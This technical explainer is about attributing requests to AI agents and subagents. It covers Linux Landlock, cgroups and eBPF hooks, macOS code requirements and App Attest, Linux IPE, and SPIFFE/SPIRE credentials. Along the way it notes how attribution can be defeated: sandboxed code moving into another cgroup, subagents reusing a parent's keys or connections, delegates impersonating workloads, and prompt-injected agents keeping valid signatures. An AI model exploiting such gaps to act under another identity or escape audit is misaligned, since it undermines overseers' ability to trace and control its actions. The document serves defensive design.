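A process's cgroup label can change because processes can move between cgroups. Landlock, a Linux feature, provides a label that a process can't remove. It lets a program restrict its own access to files, network ports and other processes without administrative privileges. Each set of restrictions is called a domain, which serves as the label. Child processes inherit their parent's domain and can add further domains inside it, but they can't leave it.

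*Sandbox IDs with Landlock* (Salaün, 2025) describes the ID that the kernel gives each Landlock domain. The first ID is a random number between 2³² and 2³³, and each later one is between 1 and 16 higher than the last. The IDs show the order in which programs created the domains, and the uneven gaps make it harder to use the IDs for hidden communication. The kernel never reuses an ID while the system is running, but two machines may use the same one, so logs from many machines should also include the boot ID, which changes each time a machine starts.

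Domains nest, so a process can be in several at once. An agent's runtime might create one domain for the session and another inside it for a subagent, and a program that the subagent runs might add a third. Salaün distinguished between a launcher checking whether a process is inside the sandbox it created and an administrator looking for the innermost domain. A gateway should look for the domain that the launcher created, because the agent's own code may have created the innermost one. In early 2025 Salaün proposed letting a service get the domain IDs through a pidfd.

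*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's guide for administrators, explains how domain IDs appear in the log of the Linux audit system, which records security events. When Landlock denies a request, the log record includes the ID of the domain that blocked it. The first such record for a domain also includes the process ID, user ID and program path of the process that created the domain. When the domain ends, a final record gives the total number of denials.

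An investigator can use Landlock's audit records to see which sandbox tried to open a forbidden file, even if the process lasted only a moment. Requests that Landlock allowed do not produce these records, so if a subagent is allowed to contact the code repository and misuses that access, its domain ID won't appear in the log for that request. The audit system can also drop records of denied requests when its queue is full, and some settings suppress them.

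Salaün also said that processes should inherit a proper container ID and be unable to change it, although they might extend it, and that the ID should stay unique over time so that it can be used in evidence about a machine's state. Landlock's IDs meet the first requirement but need the boot ID to meet the last. People have wanted a container ID for some time, and the abstract of Salaün's talk points to conference sessions about it from 2018 and 2024.

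### Audit session numbers

The audit system has its own, older session number. When someone logs in, the login software sets a login user ID on their first process, and the kernel assigns a new session number. Child processes inherit both, and neither changes if the user later switches to the administrator's account. They appear in the log as the fields auid and ses, respectively.

Once a process has a login ID, changing it requires an administrative privilege, and an administrator can forbid changes altogether. A process that has never had a login ID can set its own, so an agent started by a background service might supply a false value if nothing else prevents it.

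The number is good evidence of which login an action came from, and that login can often be traced to a person. But it is too coarse to tell agents apart, because all the agents and subagents that a developer starts from one terminal have the same number, and agents started by background services usually have only a placeholder.

### Network connections

Agents mostly reach a gateway over TCP, which gives the gateway a source address and port number but no way to get a pidfd. On the machine where the agents run, there are two ways to identify the sandbox a connection came from.

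One method is to give each sandbox its own network namespace, connected to the host by a pair of virtual network interfaces, one inside the sandbox and one on the host. Everything the sandbox sends passes through its own pair, so the host interface identifies the sandbox as a separate socket would. Code with enough privilege inside the namespace can put a false source address on its packets, but it can't choose a different interface on the host. The gateway should therefore identify the sandbox by the host interface, or the host should discard packets whose source address doesn't match that interface. If the host rewrites all source addresses before the traffic reaches a gateway elsewhere, the gateway can't identify the sandbox by either interface or address. The method also can't separate two subagents that share a namespace.

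The other way is to use a hook inside the Linux kernel. Administrators can load small programs, called eBPF programs, which the kernel checks and then runs when certain events occur, such as a process opening a connection. The program can read the cgroup ID stored with the socket and save it with the connection's source address and port. When the connection reaches the gateway, the gateway looks up that address and port to find the cgroup. This works for subagents that share a container, provided each has its own cgroup. A cgroup ID is valid only on its own machine, so a remote gateway needs a component on the agent's host to do the lookup and pass on the result.

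Liu's *bpf*, a change now in the kernel, added a function that lets such programs read a cgroup's attributes, so the hook can find Wick's kind of description without querying another program. A later patch series would let them read a label on an individual socket. A process can write such a label on a socket it holds, so unless the launcher prevents changes, the label shows only what that process wrote.

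The hook has the limitation Koutný described. If the runtime creates a socket and a subagent inherits it, the stored cgroup is the runtime's. A program that checks which process is opening the connection will identify a subagent that connects through an inherited socket, but, like the hook, it will miss a subagent that takes over a connection already open.

### A cgroup for each tool call

AgentCgroup, whose memory measurements appeared earlier, comes close to labelling individual tool calls. Zheng and colleagues gave each agent a cgroup and put a wrapper in front of the shell, which required no changes to the agent's software. When the runtime executes a command through the shell's usual interface, the wrapper creates a cgroup below the agent's, moves the command's process into it, records the command's duration and memory use, and deletes the cgroup when the command ends.

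The wrapper gives each shell command its own cgroup, but it doesn't cover tools that run inside the runtime or searches that run on the model provider's servers. In the 144 runs, shell commands took up 98.8% of tool time with one model and 80.6% with the other, where calls to subagents took up a further 17.3%. Reading or editing a file usually took less than half a second, so the wrapper may miss many small actions even where it covers nearly all the tool time.

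Zheng and colleagues built the system to control resources, and it would need changes before it could identify callers. The temporary cgroup's name contains a process number and a time, but not the subagent that requested the command. The wrapper also needs permission to move processes, and hostile code in the sandbox with the same permission could move itself into another command's cgroup. Any program started without the wrapper stays in its parent's cgroup.

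Zheng and colleagues evaluated AgentCgroup by replaying recorded memory use from three agent sessions, each in its own cgroup, at 50 times the original speed. With AgentCgroup's controls, the slowest 5% of memory requests in the high-priority session took at least 50 milliseconds, down from 71. The replay tested memory control between sessions, so it doesn't show whether the labels would be reliable. They describe the wrapper's overhead as negligible and leave trials with live agents to future work.

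### Labelling the script's request

Suppose that, in the running example, a launcher outside the container creates a cgroup for the session, with one child cgroup for the runtime and another for subagent B. The runtime needs its own cgroup because, with the usual memory controls, a cgroup that divides resources among its children can't hold processes itself. The launcher moves B into its cgroup before B runs anything, attaches a description to each cgroup, and gives the container no write access to the cgroup tree.

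B's script then starts in B's cgroup and stays there, even if B exits first. When the script opens a connection, a kernel hook on the host saves the cgroup ID, which the gateway can use to attribute the request to B. The gateway no longer has to trace the chain of parent processes before they exit. But if the script sends its request over a connection that the runtime opened, the gateway finds the runtime's cgroup instead of B's.

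Subagent A shares the runtime's process, so the launcher can't give it a cgroup of its own. Its shell commands start in the runtime's cgroup, as the main agent's do. For each command, the runtime could ask the launcher for a separate cgroup and tell it which conversation the command came from. The gateway could then distinguish A's commands from the main agent's. The kernel would keep each command in its cgroup, but it couldn't check that the runtime had named the right conversation, so the gateway would be relying on the runtime for that. Requests from tools built into the runtime would still look the same whichever conversation they came from.

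## What does a code signature show about the caller?

Sockets and cgroups can show which process or sandbox sent a request, but they don't identify the program that was running. A service may need to know this too, for example to give a developer's access token to the agent's runtime but not to a script the runtime started. A code signature connects a program's contents to whoever released it, so it is better evidence than the program's name, which is unreliable because anyone can set it.

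### Hashes, signatures and signers

A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short value of fixed length. A small change to the file produces a different value, and with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same value. To sign a program, its publisher hashes it and signs the result with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the program hasn't changed since it was signed. A certificate connects the public key to a name, and an authority that the operating system trusts signs the certificate.

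On a Mac, that authority is Apple. Apple's technical note *TN3161* describes a chain of three certificates, with Apple's root certificate at the top and the developer's own at the bottom. The developer's certificate contains a Team ID, which identifies the developer's account. A program can instead have an ad hoc signature, which has no chain back to Apple. The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of code signing on Macs* (2025) calls this a weak form of identification, since almost all the value of a signature comes from tracing it to an authority.

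The developer signs a code directory, which lists hashes of the program's contents, rather than the program file itself. According to Apple's *TN3126*, the signing tool hashes each page of the program (4,096 bytes in Apple's example) and lists the hashes in this directory. The directory also has hashes of the program's resource files and of its entitlements, which are the special permissions it claims. The hash of the directory itself, called the cdhash, identifies one exact build of the program.

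macOS makes these checks at different times. Since 2012, a component called Gatekeeper has checked the signer and the integrity of apps from untrusted sources when they first run. The kernel can also check each page against its hash as it loads the page into memory, so it doesn't have to read the whole program before starting it. It doesn't always do so, but a set of protections called the hardened runtime turns this on by default.

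Apple warns that successful verification of a code signature shows only that the code's files are complete and unmodified and that its certificate passes a basic check, not that the code is fit for a particular purpose. Someone who steals a developer's private key can sign other programs as that developer.

### From one build to one product

The cdhash changes with every update, so a service that accepted only one cdhash would reject the next release. Services on a Mac therefore usually test callers against a code requirement, which Apple's *Applying Code Requirements* defines as a condition that code must satisfy to be valid for some purpose. A simplified requirement for an imaginary agent runtime might be:

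```
anchor apple generic
and identifier "com.example.agent"
and certificate leaf[subject.OU] = "TEAM123456"
```

The first line requires a certificate chain that ends at Apple. The second requires a specific program identifier, and the third a specific Team ID. Another developer can copy the identifier but can't get a certificate with that Team ID.

Each signed program also has a designated requirement, which a verifier uses to decide whether the program is the same code it has seen before. Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature* gives the example of Apple Mail, whose requirement might be that Apple signed it and that its identifier is com.apple.Mail. A new version that meets the requirement still counts as Mail, even if the executable is completely different. An old release with a known flaw can meet it too, so a service has to check the version or the cdhash as well to exclude that release.

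### Checking the caller on a Mac

Mac programs often call local services through XPC, Apple's system for sending messages between processes. The kernel can supply an audit token with each message. The token contains the sender's process number and its user and group IDs, which SO_PEERCRED also provides on Linux. It also contains a version number that changes when a process starts or replaces its program, so another process that later gets the same process number will have a different token.

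A service that uses only the process number to look up a caller's code signature can check the wrong program. The security blog theevilbit describes this flaw in F-Secure SAFE (CVE-2020-14977). F-Secure fixed the flaw in version 17.8.

Developers rarely need to handle the token themselves. An Apple support engineer advised in *Get token audit for a NSXPCConnection* that this is not the best way to restrict access to a service. *Inside Code Signing Technotes* (2022), a blog post that quotes Apple's documentation, gives the recommended way, which is to set a code requirement on the connection. The check then works as follows:

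1. The service gives XPC the requirement before it accepts any messages.
2. When a message arrives, the system finds the code signature of the process that sent it.
3. The system evaluates the requirement against that signature.
4. If the sender meets the requirement, the service receives the message. If not, XPC reports an error.

An application can set a requirement for the service it calls, but the protection is weaker in that direction. In *Outgoing XPC message goes through to untrusted Peer*, a developer reported replacing a service with a malicious program that didn't meet the requirement. The application got the expected error, but only after the malicious program had received its message. A runtime therefore shouldn't put a secret in its first message to a service.

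The caller can also weaken the check by loading plug-ins, because a plug-in's code runs inside the signed program with the same access. An option called library validation limits which code a program can load, so a service should prefer callers that use it.

A code requirement can't distinguish between two running copies of the same program. A service needs the audit token for that. In *Supported public API to prebind a macOS process occurrence*, Quinn, an Apple support engineer, calls this token the canonical identifier for comparing processes. Quinn suggests that a launcher start the process suspended, when it can't yet have sent anything and its process ID can't be reused. The launcher reads the process's audit token before letting it run, and the service can later compare this token with the one that comes with a message. This comparison would distinguish a subagent from its parent if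 each had its own process.

Quinn warned that a macOS update could break these interfaces because they depend closely on the kernel. According to an engineer in *New EndpointSecurity helper functions*, macOS 27 offers an alternative, a new function that lets a program monitor its own descendants and that Apple intends mainly for controlling agents.

### Keys that belong to one application

A service can avoid checking the caller's signature on every request by accepting a key that only one signed application can use. macOS stores keys and passwords in the keychain, where an application can reach shared items only if it belongs to their access group. The application claims this membership in its entitlements, and a provisioning profile from Apple must authorize the claim. *Inside Code Signing Technotes* quotes Apple as saying that this stops other developers from impersonating an app to steal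 its keychain items.

This is useful for agents because it separates the runtime from the programs it starts. If the runtime keeps its key in such a group, a Python script it starts can't read the key from the keychain, even though both run under the same user account. The script may still be able to get the runtime to sign requests for it, so the runtime has to control which requests it signs.

App Attest, an Apple service, lets a server on another machine check an application in a similar way. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), a session from its developer conference, describes three stages:

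1. The application creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that keeps the private key.
2. The application requests an attestation for the key, and its server checks this to confirm that the key belongs to an unmodified copy of the app on genuine Apple hardware.
3. The application signs later requests with the key. Each signature includes a counter, which the server checks to detect repeated requests.

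Apple announced in the session that App Attest would work on macOS 27, but its other statements don't entirely agree. One engineer wrote in *macOS support?* that it would work the same across all Apple platforms. Another wrote in *AppAttest for MacOS27* that on a Mac only the main app, not its extensions, can create and use keys. A reply in *DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27* also rules out background services and other processes that aren't full apps. Apple's *isSupported* reference page still listed the service as unsupported on every Mac in August 2026.

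App Attest appears to work on the released version of macOS. On Apple's *App Attest & DeviceCheck* forum, a developer reported getting an attestation from a Mac app on macOS 27.0.1. The developer's server rejected it before checking the signature, because it came from Apple's production environment instead of the development one the server expected. Full Mac apps can probably use App Attest, but command-line agents and background runtimes probably can't. A command-line agent would have to send its requests through a Mac app, and the server would then identify the app.

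An app could create a separate App Attest key for each subagent. The server would still have to rely on the app to use the right key for each conversation, because every key is tied to the same Team ID and program identifier. Apple gives servers an approximate count of the keys attested on a device over 30 days, to help them spot a compromised device acting as a broker for others. An app that made a key for every subagent could make its device look like such a broker.

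It's also unclear how well App Attest on a Mac withstands an intruder who controls the kernel. According to a developer on the same forum, Apple says that a Mac's attestation reflects whether System Integrity Protection, which stops even administrators from changing protected parts of macOS, is on. The developer asked whether the Secure Enclave enforces this or the system only reads a setting, but had received no answer.

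### Why the program's path is weak evidence on Linux

Most Linux systems don't require ordinary programs to be signed, so a service often looks at the path of the caller's program instead. The link /proc/PID/exe points to the file that a process is running. A service can use a pidfd to make sure it reads the link for the right process.

Simon Ser, a Wayland developer, asked for a way to get a pidfd from a socket so that a service could identify its callers. In *Re: SO_PEERCRED and pidfd*, the kernel developer Biederman (2020) replied that this still wouldn't make the /proc/PID/exe link trustworthy, because a process can change the link to point to any file it can map into memory. The service could therefore read the right process's link and still get the name of the wrong program. Biederman thought that handing out trusted sockets at the start worked, and wasn't certain that anything much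 better existed.

The path also shows only where a file is, so if hostile code can replace the file, the same path leads to a different program. Even a genuine program may be running with a library or configuration file that an attacker chose.

### fs-verity and Integrity Policy Enforcement

fs-verity, a Linux feature, addresses the problem of replaced or altered files. It makes a file read-only and computes a hash for each block, then hashes those hashes until one value, the digest, represents the whole file. The kernel checks each block when it reads it from storage. dm-verity does the same for an entire storage device. A service that knows the digest of an approved program can compare it with the digest of the caller's file, wherever that file is, but it still has to find out which file the caller is running.

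Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) uses these features to decide what may run. The administrator writes the policy, which might allow only programs with an approved fs-verity digest or programs from a certain dm-verity device. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, the kernel applies the policy when a process starts a program or maps executable code into its memory. If IPE blocks the operation, it writes an audit record with the process number, the file's path where available and the rule it applied.

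On a machine with a strict IPE policy, every compiled program must be one that the administrator approved. This narrows the possible callers of a service but doesn't identify which one is calling. Biederman's objection matters less on such a machine, although a process could still pass itself off as another approved program.

IPE works best on machines with a fixed purpose, such as a network firewall, according to Linux kernel documentation. Linux publishers usually sign software packages but not the files inside them, so IPE can't easily check programs that a package manager installs. A coding agent's sandbox is a particularly poor fit because the agent installs packages and compiles new programs. An administrator could apply IPE to the host and the agent's runtime, and run the agent's tools on a separate virtual machine without IPE.

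IPE accepts new policies only if they have a trusted signature, so an intruder with administrator access can't install an unsigned one that allows everything. However, a program with enough privilege can switch IPE to a mode that logs violations without blocking them. IPE isn't designed to defend against attacks on the kernel or malicious developers who hold a signing certificate. Its decisions stay on the machine, so a remote service needs remote attestation, in which the machine reports measurements of the software it has loaded.

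### Windows

Developers can sign Windows programs with Authenticode, using certificates from commercial authorities. A service that uses a named pipe, a local connection similar to a Unix domain socket, can get the caller's process number, open a handle to that process and check the signature on its program file. Opening the handle by process number has the same race condition as pidfd_open() on Linux.

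Windows identifies packaged applications more directly, by recording the package's name and publisher in the process's access token, which the kernel maintains. App Control for Business restricts which programs can run, much as IPE does. Some of Microsoft's script interpreters, including PowerShell, also apply App Control policy to scripts.

### The interpreter problem

Many agent runtimes are Python or JavaScript programs run by a general interpreter. The kernel starts the interpreter, so the service checks the interpreter's signature. Every other script on the same interpreter looks identical to the service, including one that the agent has just written. A service that trusts a signed copy of Python therefore trusts every Python program on the machine that can reach the service.

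IPE has the same problem because an interpreter reads a script as ordinary text, and the kernel doesn't treat that as running a program. Newer Linux kernels partly fix this with AT_EXECVE_CHECK, which lets an interpreter have the kernel check a script as if it were a program before running it. IPE can then apply its policy to the script. Existing interpreters don't use this check until their developers add support for it. IPE also can't verify code that a program generates in memory while it runs, as many JavaScript engines do.

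On a Mac, a developer can package the interpreter and the runtime's scripts as one signed application. The code directory then covers the scripts too, through a list of resource hashes. But the kernel's page-by-page checks apply to executable code, so a changed script may go unnoticed until something verifies the whole application.

A code signature leaves out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. The runtime receives the user's messages, the project's files and the model's output as data after the developer has signed the runtime's code. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, where no local signature covers it. If an agent is misled into following an attacker's instructions, the runtime's signature remains valid because its code hasn't changed.

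### Many subagents, one signature

Subagents often run the same program as their parent. If a runtime starts 20 copies of itself, all of them have the same cdhash, Team ID, program identifier and path on disk. Code identity can distinguish one company's agent from another's, or an approved release from a modified one, but it can't show which of the 20 copies made a request.

A developer could sign separate versions of the program for different roles, such as reading documents and editing code, so that a service could give each role different access. The signature would identify the role but not the particular subagent, and only if each role ran in its own process. To identify the instance, a service still needs a pidfd, an audit token or a cgroup, which it can check alongside the signature.

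### What build provenance adds

A signature may show who released a piece of software without showing how they built it. Build provenance is a signed record of the source code and the build process. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies build provenance to agent cards, the documents in which agents describe themselves to other agents. An attacker who can change a stored card might redirect requests or add malicious tool descriptions, even if the agent's software is genuine.

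Red Hat's experimental system signs cards with Sigstore, a set of open-source signing services, so the publisher doesn't have to keep a long-lived private key:

1. An automated build on GitHub gets a token that identifies its repository and workflow.
2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes.
3. The build signs the card and adds the repository, the exact version of the source code and the workflow.
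4. Rekor, a log that allows additions but no changes, records the signature, the certificate and the provenance.
5. The build discards the private key.

When the software that manages the agents reads a card, it checks the signature, the signer's repository and workflow, and the entry in Rekor. It separately checks the identity of the workload presenting the card. Both checks are necessary because a genuine workload may present an altered card, and a different workload may present a copy of a genuine one.

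The software currently accepts cards with no Sigstore signature, even in enforcement mode, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a signed card with an unsigned one can therefore avoid the provenance check. Red Hat also notes that neither check shows whether an agent has the skills its card lists.

Provenance is most useful after someone finds a fault in a release, because investigators can trace the release to its source code and look for other software from the same build. It doesn't help them identify which running copy made a request, since every copy from that build has the same provenance.

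### The script's signature

In the running example, suppose the runtime is a Python program, subagent B runs another copy of it, and B's script is also in Python. The gateway on the host can find the program file behind each process and, if the image's builder enabled fs-verity, check its digest. The digest is the same for all three because they run on the same interpreter, so it shows only that the caller is running a genuine copy of Python.

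If the vendor supplies the runtime as a single compiled program, the gateway can separate the script from the other two. It could then refuse direct requests from the script and accept only those that come through the vendor's program, where the runtime can record which subagent made them. B and the main agent would still have the same digest, so the gateway would need B's pidfd or cgroup to tell them apart. It would still depend on the runtime's labels to identify requests from subagent A.

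The code repository can't make any of these checks itself, because it is on another machine.

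## How does a workload get a credential that other machines can check?

The code repository in the running example must check a request using only what arrives over the network. Many services accept an API key, but somebody must first put the key on the agent's machine. A workload credential is a short-lived signed document that names a workload. Software on the host issues it after checking facts about the running workload, so nobody has to install a secret beforehand.

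SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for these credentials. It defines how to write a workload's name, called a SPIFFE ID, such as spiffe://example.org/coding-agent. In this example, "example.org" is the trust domain, usually an organisation or department that runs its own issuing system, and "/coding-agent" identifies a workload within it.

SPIRE is software that implements the standard. It consists of a central SPIRE server, which holds the signing keys and the list of workloads, and a SPIRE agent on every machine, or node. A SPIRE agent is a daemon, an ordinary background program, not an AI agent.

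### From the machine to the workload

SPIRE issues a credential in five steps:

1. The SPIRE agent proves to the server which machine it is running on.
2. The server sends the SPIRE agent the registration entries for that machine. Each entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with the facts that a workload must match to receive it.
3. A workload connects to the SPIRE agent, usually through a Unix domain socket, and asks for its identity.
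4. The SPIRE agent collects facts about the calling process.
5. The SPIRE agent compares these facts with the entries and returns a credential for each entry that matches.

*SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) illustrates the first step with a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud. The SPIRE agent presents an identity document that Amazon issues to each virtual machine. The server verifies the document, then requests more details from Amazon, such as the machine's security group. On other machines, the SPIRE agent can use a token from the server, a Kubernetes token or a key in a security chip, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. The SPIRE agent must also check that it has reached the real server, normally with a certificate that the administrator supplied. A setting for test systems skips this check, which could let a network attacker take control of the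 SPIRE installation.

A workload that has just started has no secret to present in the third step. Under SPIFFE, the local endpoint therefore must not require direct authentication, and the workload must not have to take an active part in its own identification. SPIRE instead gets the caller's process ID from the kernel's record of the socket, as with SO_PEERCRED. SPIFFE also allows the container manager to put a separate socket in each container, as Flatpak does for desktop applications.

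For a process in a container, the SPIRE agent uses the cgroup to find the container, then queries Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, for the container's details. Each fact the agent collects about a process is called a selector and has a type and a value. For example, unix:uid:1000 means the process runs under user ID 1000.

### Two subagents with one name

Suppose an administrator registers a coding agent with this entry:

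```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://example.org/coding-agent
Selectors:  k8s:ns:agents
            k8s:sa:coder
```

The entry requires a Kubernetes namespace called "agents" and a service account called "coder". A Kubernetes namespace is a named division of a cluster of machines and is unrelated to the kernel namespaces described earlier. A service account is the account a pod uses to interact with Kubernetes.

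The agent starts three subagents. The editing and testing subagents run as processes in the agent's pod, while the search subagent runs in a separate pod with its own service account.

| Subagent | Namespace | Service account | Pod | User ID | Name received |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Editing | agents | coder | coder-1 | 1000 | coding-agent |
| Testing | agents | coder | coder-1 | 1000 | coding-agent |
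| Search | agents | searcher | search-1 | 1000 | None from this entry |

An entry matches when the caller has every selector the entry lists, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group. The editing and testing subagents have both required selectors, so they match regardless of any others they have. The search subagent lacks the "coder" account, so it needs its own entry to get any credential.

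The editing and testing subagents also receive the same key. According to Unit 42, the SPIRE agent creates a key pair for each registration entry, gets a certificate from the server and caches both. It gives the same certificate and private key to every local workload that matches the entry. The repository therefore can't tell the two subagents apart by the certificate's serial number or public key either.

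SPIRE's experimental limit on how often workloads may request credentials also counts callers with identical selectors as one, so a faulty subagent could use up the allowance it shares with another in the same pod.

### Selectors that would separate them

The administrator could write a narrower entry for each subagent by adding a selector whose value differs between them. SPIFFE's *Agent plugin* lists the facts that SPIRE can read about an ordinary Unix process, and Unit 42 lists those it reads from Kubernetes. The most useful ones for subagents are:

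| Added selector | When it separates two subagents |
| :- | :- |
| k8s:container-name | Each runs in its own container within the pod |
| k8s:pod-uid | Each has its own pod, even with a shared service account |
| unix:uid | Each runs under its own user account |
| unix:path or unix:sha256 | Each runs a different program file |

Neither list includes the process number, the parent process or the conversation with the model, so the launcher has to create some difference that SPIRE can read. Separate user accounts are probably the easiest difference to create for subagents in one pod. Child processes normally inherit the account, so a subagent's scripts match the same entry as the subagent. Selectors based on the program file don't help if the subagents all run the same program. They also require the administrator to turn on an optional setting and let the SPIRE agent read details of other users'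 processes.

As well as adding narrow entries, the administrator has to delete or narrow the original broad one. SPIRE gives a workload every identity it qualifies for, so if the broad entry remains, the editing subagent will match both entries and could still present itself as "coding-agent". An entry also can't cover everything in the pod except the testing subagent, because the subset rule can require a fact but can't exclude one. The runtime therefore needs its own user account too.

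### What registration costs

If each subagent has its own entry, a runtime with 20 subagents needs 21 entries, including one for itself. Somebody must create each subagent's entry on the server and remove it when the subagent ends. With many short-lived subagents, a program would have to do this. That program needs permission to create entries, so anyone who takes it over could assign names to their own workloads.

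Registration also takes time. By default, the SPIRE agent checks the server for changes every five seconds, and the server must then sign a certificate for the new entry. A subagent that requests its certificate too early gets an error and can try again. If the SPIRE agent loses contact with the server, it waits longer after each failed attempt, up to four minutes by default. The delay matters little for a service that runs for months, but a subagent with a ten-second task might spend half its running time waiting for a certificate.

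An administrator could avoid the delay by registering 20 user accounts in advance and letting subagents take turns with them. Each name would then refer to an account rather than a subagent, so the launcher would have to record which subagent used each account and when. A credential may also remain valid after its subagent has ended. If the next subagent gets the same account immediately, the SPIRE agent may give it the same cached certificate, and the repository can't distinguish the new subagent's requests from those made with the previous subagent's copy. The launcher should wait to reuse an account until its old credentials have expired.

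### Requesting a name for another process

Some workloads can't identify themselves to a SPIRE agent. SPIRE's Delegated Identity API lets an approved program, the delegate, request credentials for them in either of two ways. One way is to give the SPIRE agent a process number, and the agent then collects the facts about that process. SPIFFE warns that the delegate must make sure no other process takes over that number during the request, and suggests using a pidfd to do this on Linux.

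The delegate can also supply the selectors directly. SPIRE then looks for matching entries without checking that the selectors are true. A launcher could use this to get a separate name for a subagent that is only a second conversation inside the runtime's process. The name would be correct only if the launcher and the runtime had identified the right conversation.

A delegate using this API can impersonate any workload whose credentials it can get from the local SPIRE agent, and SPIFFE describes this as intentional. An agent runtime that processes untrusted text is a poor choice of delegate, because an attacker who took it over could impersonate unrelated workloads on the same machine. A small launcher outside the container would be safer.

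In the newer Broker API, which is still experimental, the requesting program refers to a process number or a Kubernetes object, and the SPIRE agent collects the facts about it. The program can't supply selectors itself. By default, SPIRE refuses process numbers sent over a network connection because they are meaningful only on the local machine. The Broker API is therefore better suited to subagents with their own processes or pods, but a program can't use it to identify one conversation inside a process.

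### Certificates and tokens

SPIRE mainly issues credentials in two formats, X.509 certificates and JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). An X.509 certificate contains the SPIFFE ID and a public key, and the workload also receives the matching private key. Workloads usually present the certificate through mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides identify themselves. The workload signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, and the repository checks that signature with the public key in the certificate. The repository then checks the certificate against the trust domain's public keys. The private key never crosses the network, because the SPIRE agent creates it on the workload's machine.

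A JWT is signed text that contains the SPIFFE ID, the intended recipient and an expiry time. The workload sends the whole token with its request. It is a bearer token, so anyone who gets a copy can use it with the intended recipient until it expires. For this reason, Vega recommends X.509 certificates wherever possible.

If a gateway between the agent and the repository ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, the repository receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. A JWT can pass through the gateway, although the gateway could copy it.

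*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a third format that combines the two advantages. A Workload Identity Token (WIT) contains a name and a public key. For each message, the workload uses its private key to sign a second, short-lived token that names the recipient and includes an expiry time and a unique number. The repository can then check the key behind each request even if the request has passed through a gateway, and someone who copies only the WIT can't use it. SPIRE can issue WITs, but the feature is experimental and off by default.

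All these credentials expire quickly. Vega's last one hour by default, and administrators can change this for each identity. SPIRE normally replaces an X.509 certificate halfway through its life, so a workload that asks for a one-hour certificate usually gets one with 30 to 60 minutes left. A stolen key is useful only until the credential expires, unless the thief can keep getting new ones. Many subagents finish much sooner, so a credential may still work long after its subagent has finished.

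### Possession and origin

When the repository accepts a certificate, it has verified that the other side can use the matching private key. SPIRE checks the process that requests the certificate, but not which process uses it afterwards. A parent can pass the certificate and key to its child, or write them to a folder that another subagent can read. A subagent that uses them then appears to the repository as the parent, and every signature is valid.

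A process can also use another process's name without holding the key. It may inherit an authenticated connection from its parent, or ask the parent to send a request. Keeping the key in a security chip makes it harder to copy, but the parent can still use it on behalf of its child.

A credential is therefore evidence that a request came from either the named workload or something else with access to its key or connection. The difference may not matter if every process with that access belongs to the same agent. It matters more if two subagents have different permissions, because the one with fewer permissions can act under the other's name whenever it can get the other's credential.

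Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model have no access to an agent's credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. But a script run by a coding agent can still request the credential itself if the script can reach the SPIRE agent's socket and matches the same entry. To prevent this, the launcher can run tools in a container without that socket, or under a user account that matches no entry. The runtime would then keep the credential and decide which requests to send for its tools.

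### What SPIRE has to trust

*Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)*, by Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, analyzes an early version of SPIRE and describes how its agent relies on "locally-trusted workload attributes". The agent reads these from the kernel or other trusted components on the same machine. If those components supply false information, SPIRE can issue a genuine credential to the wrong process. In 2020 Vega pointed out that the SPIRE agent, as configured, didn't verify the identity of the local Kubernetes service it queried about pods, and suggested turning that check on where Kubernetes supported it.

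The analysis also treats an application and a helper program in the same security boundary as one workload. Two subagents running in one pod under the same user account are in a similar situation. SPIRE can keep a misled agent from getting the credentials of a properly isolated pod, but it was not designed to separate programs that can read each other's memory or files.

Unit 42 reported in 2026 that an intruder with root access on a node can obtain the identities of the workloads there. An administrator can limit the damage by tying sensitive entries to a few machines, because the server sends each SPIRE agent only the entries for its own machine. Vega warns that an attacker who can change the server's database could register new workloads or add their own keys to the ones that other workloads trust, after which no name in the trust domain is reliable.

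### One identifier for each agent

SPIFFE doesn't specify how many running programs may share a name, and engineers disagree about what to do for AI agents. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload. They require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE ID and must stay the same for as long as the identity exists. Audit records must include this identifier and the user or system for which the agent acted.

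The case for this approach is that existing standards already cover most of what agents need. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by one of the draft's co-authors, says the field has "an assembly gap" rather than a gap in its standards. Reusing those standards would also spare services from supporting a different identity system for every agent vendor.

The latest version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft under its original name is from July 2026. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft as a working-group document, which is a starting point for the group's work and not a standard. The March version had a separate layer for attestation, the checks made before an agent gets a credential. The July version makes these checks part of issuing the credential and calls them posture assessment. The results can affect which identifier the credential contains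 and how long it lasts.

The rule of one identifier per agent doesn't define what counts as one agent. Four running copies of a program could count as one agent or four. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a blog post from a software vendor, argues that they should count as four. It describes how Istio, a system that manages connections between services, takes a workload's SPIFFE ID from its Kubernetes service account. If Kubernetes runs four copies of a trading agent under one account, all four have the same SPIFFE ID.

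Shared names work well for copies of a web server, since any copy should handle a request the same way. Copies of an agent can behave differently because their behaviour also depends on their prompts, memory and earlier conversations. In the post's example, one of four trading agents starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. while the other three behave differently. An auditor couldn't tell from the shared name which agent made the purchases. The post proposes adding an instance number to each SPIFFE ID, such as /instance/001.

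This is a good argument for separate names in logs, but a weaker one for separate permissions. All four trading agents may be allowed to make the same trades, and an administrator can't write a policy in advance for names that don't exist yet. The post acknowledges this problem and leaves it for later. The service could grant access based on the shared part of the name and record the full name in its log. An instance number also doesn't identify a session, since one copy may work for several users in turn.

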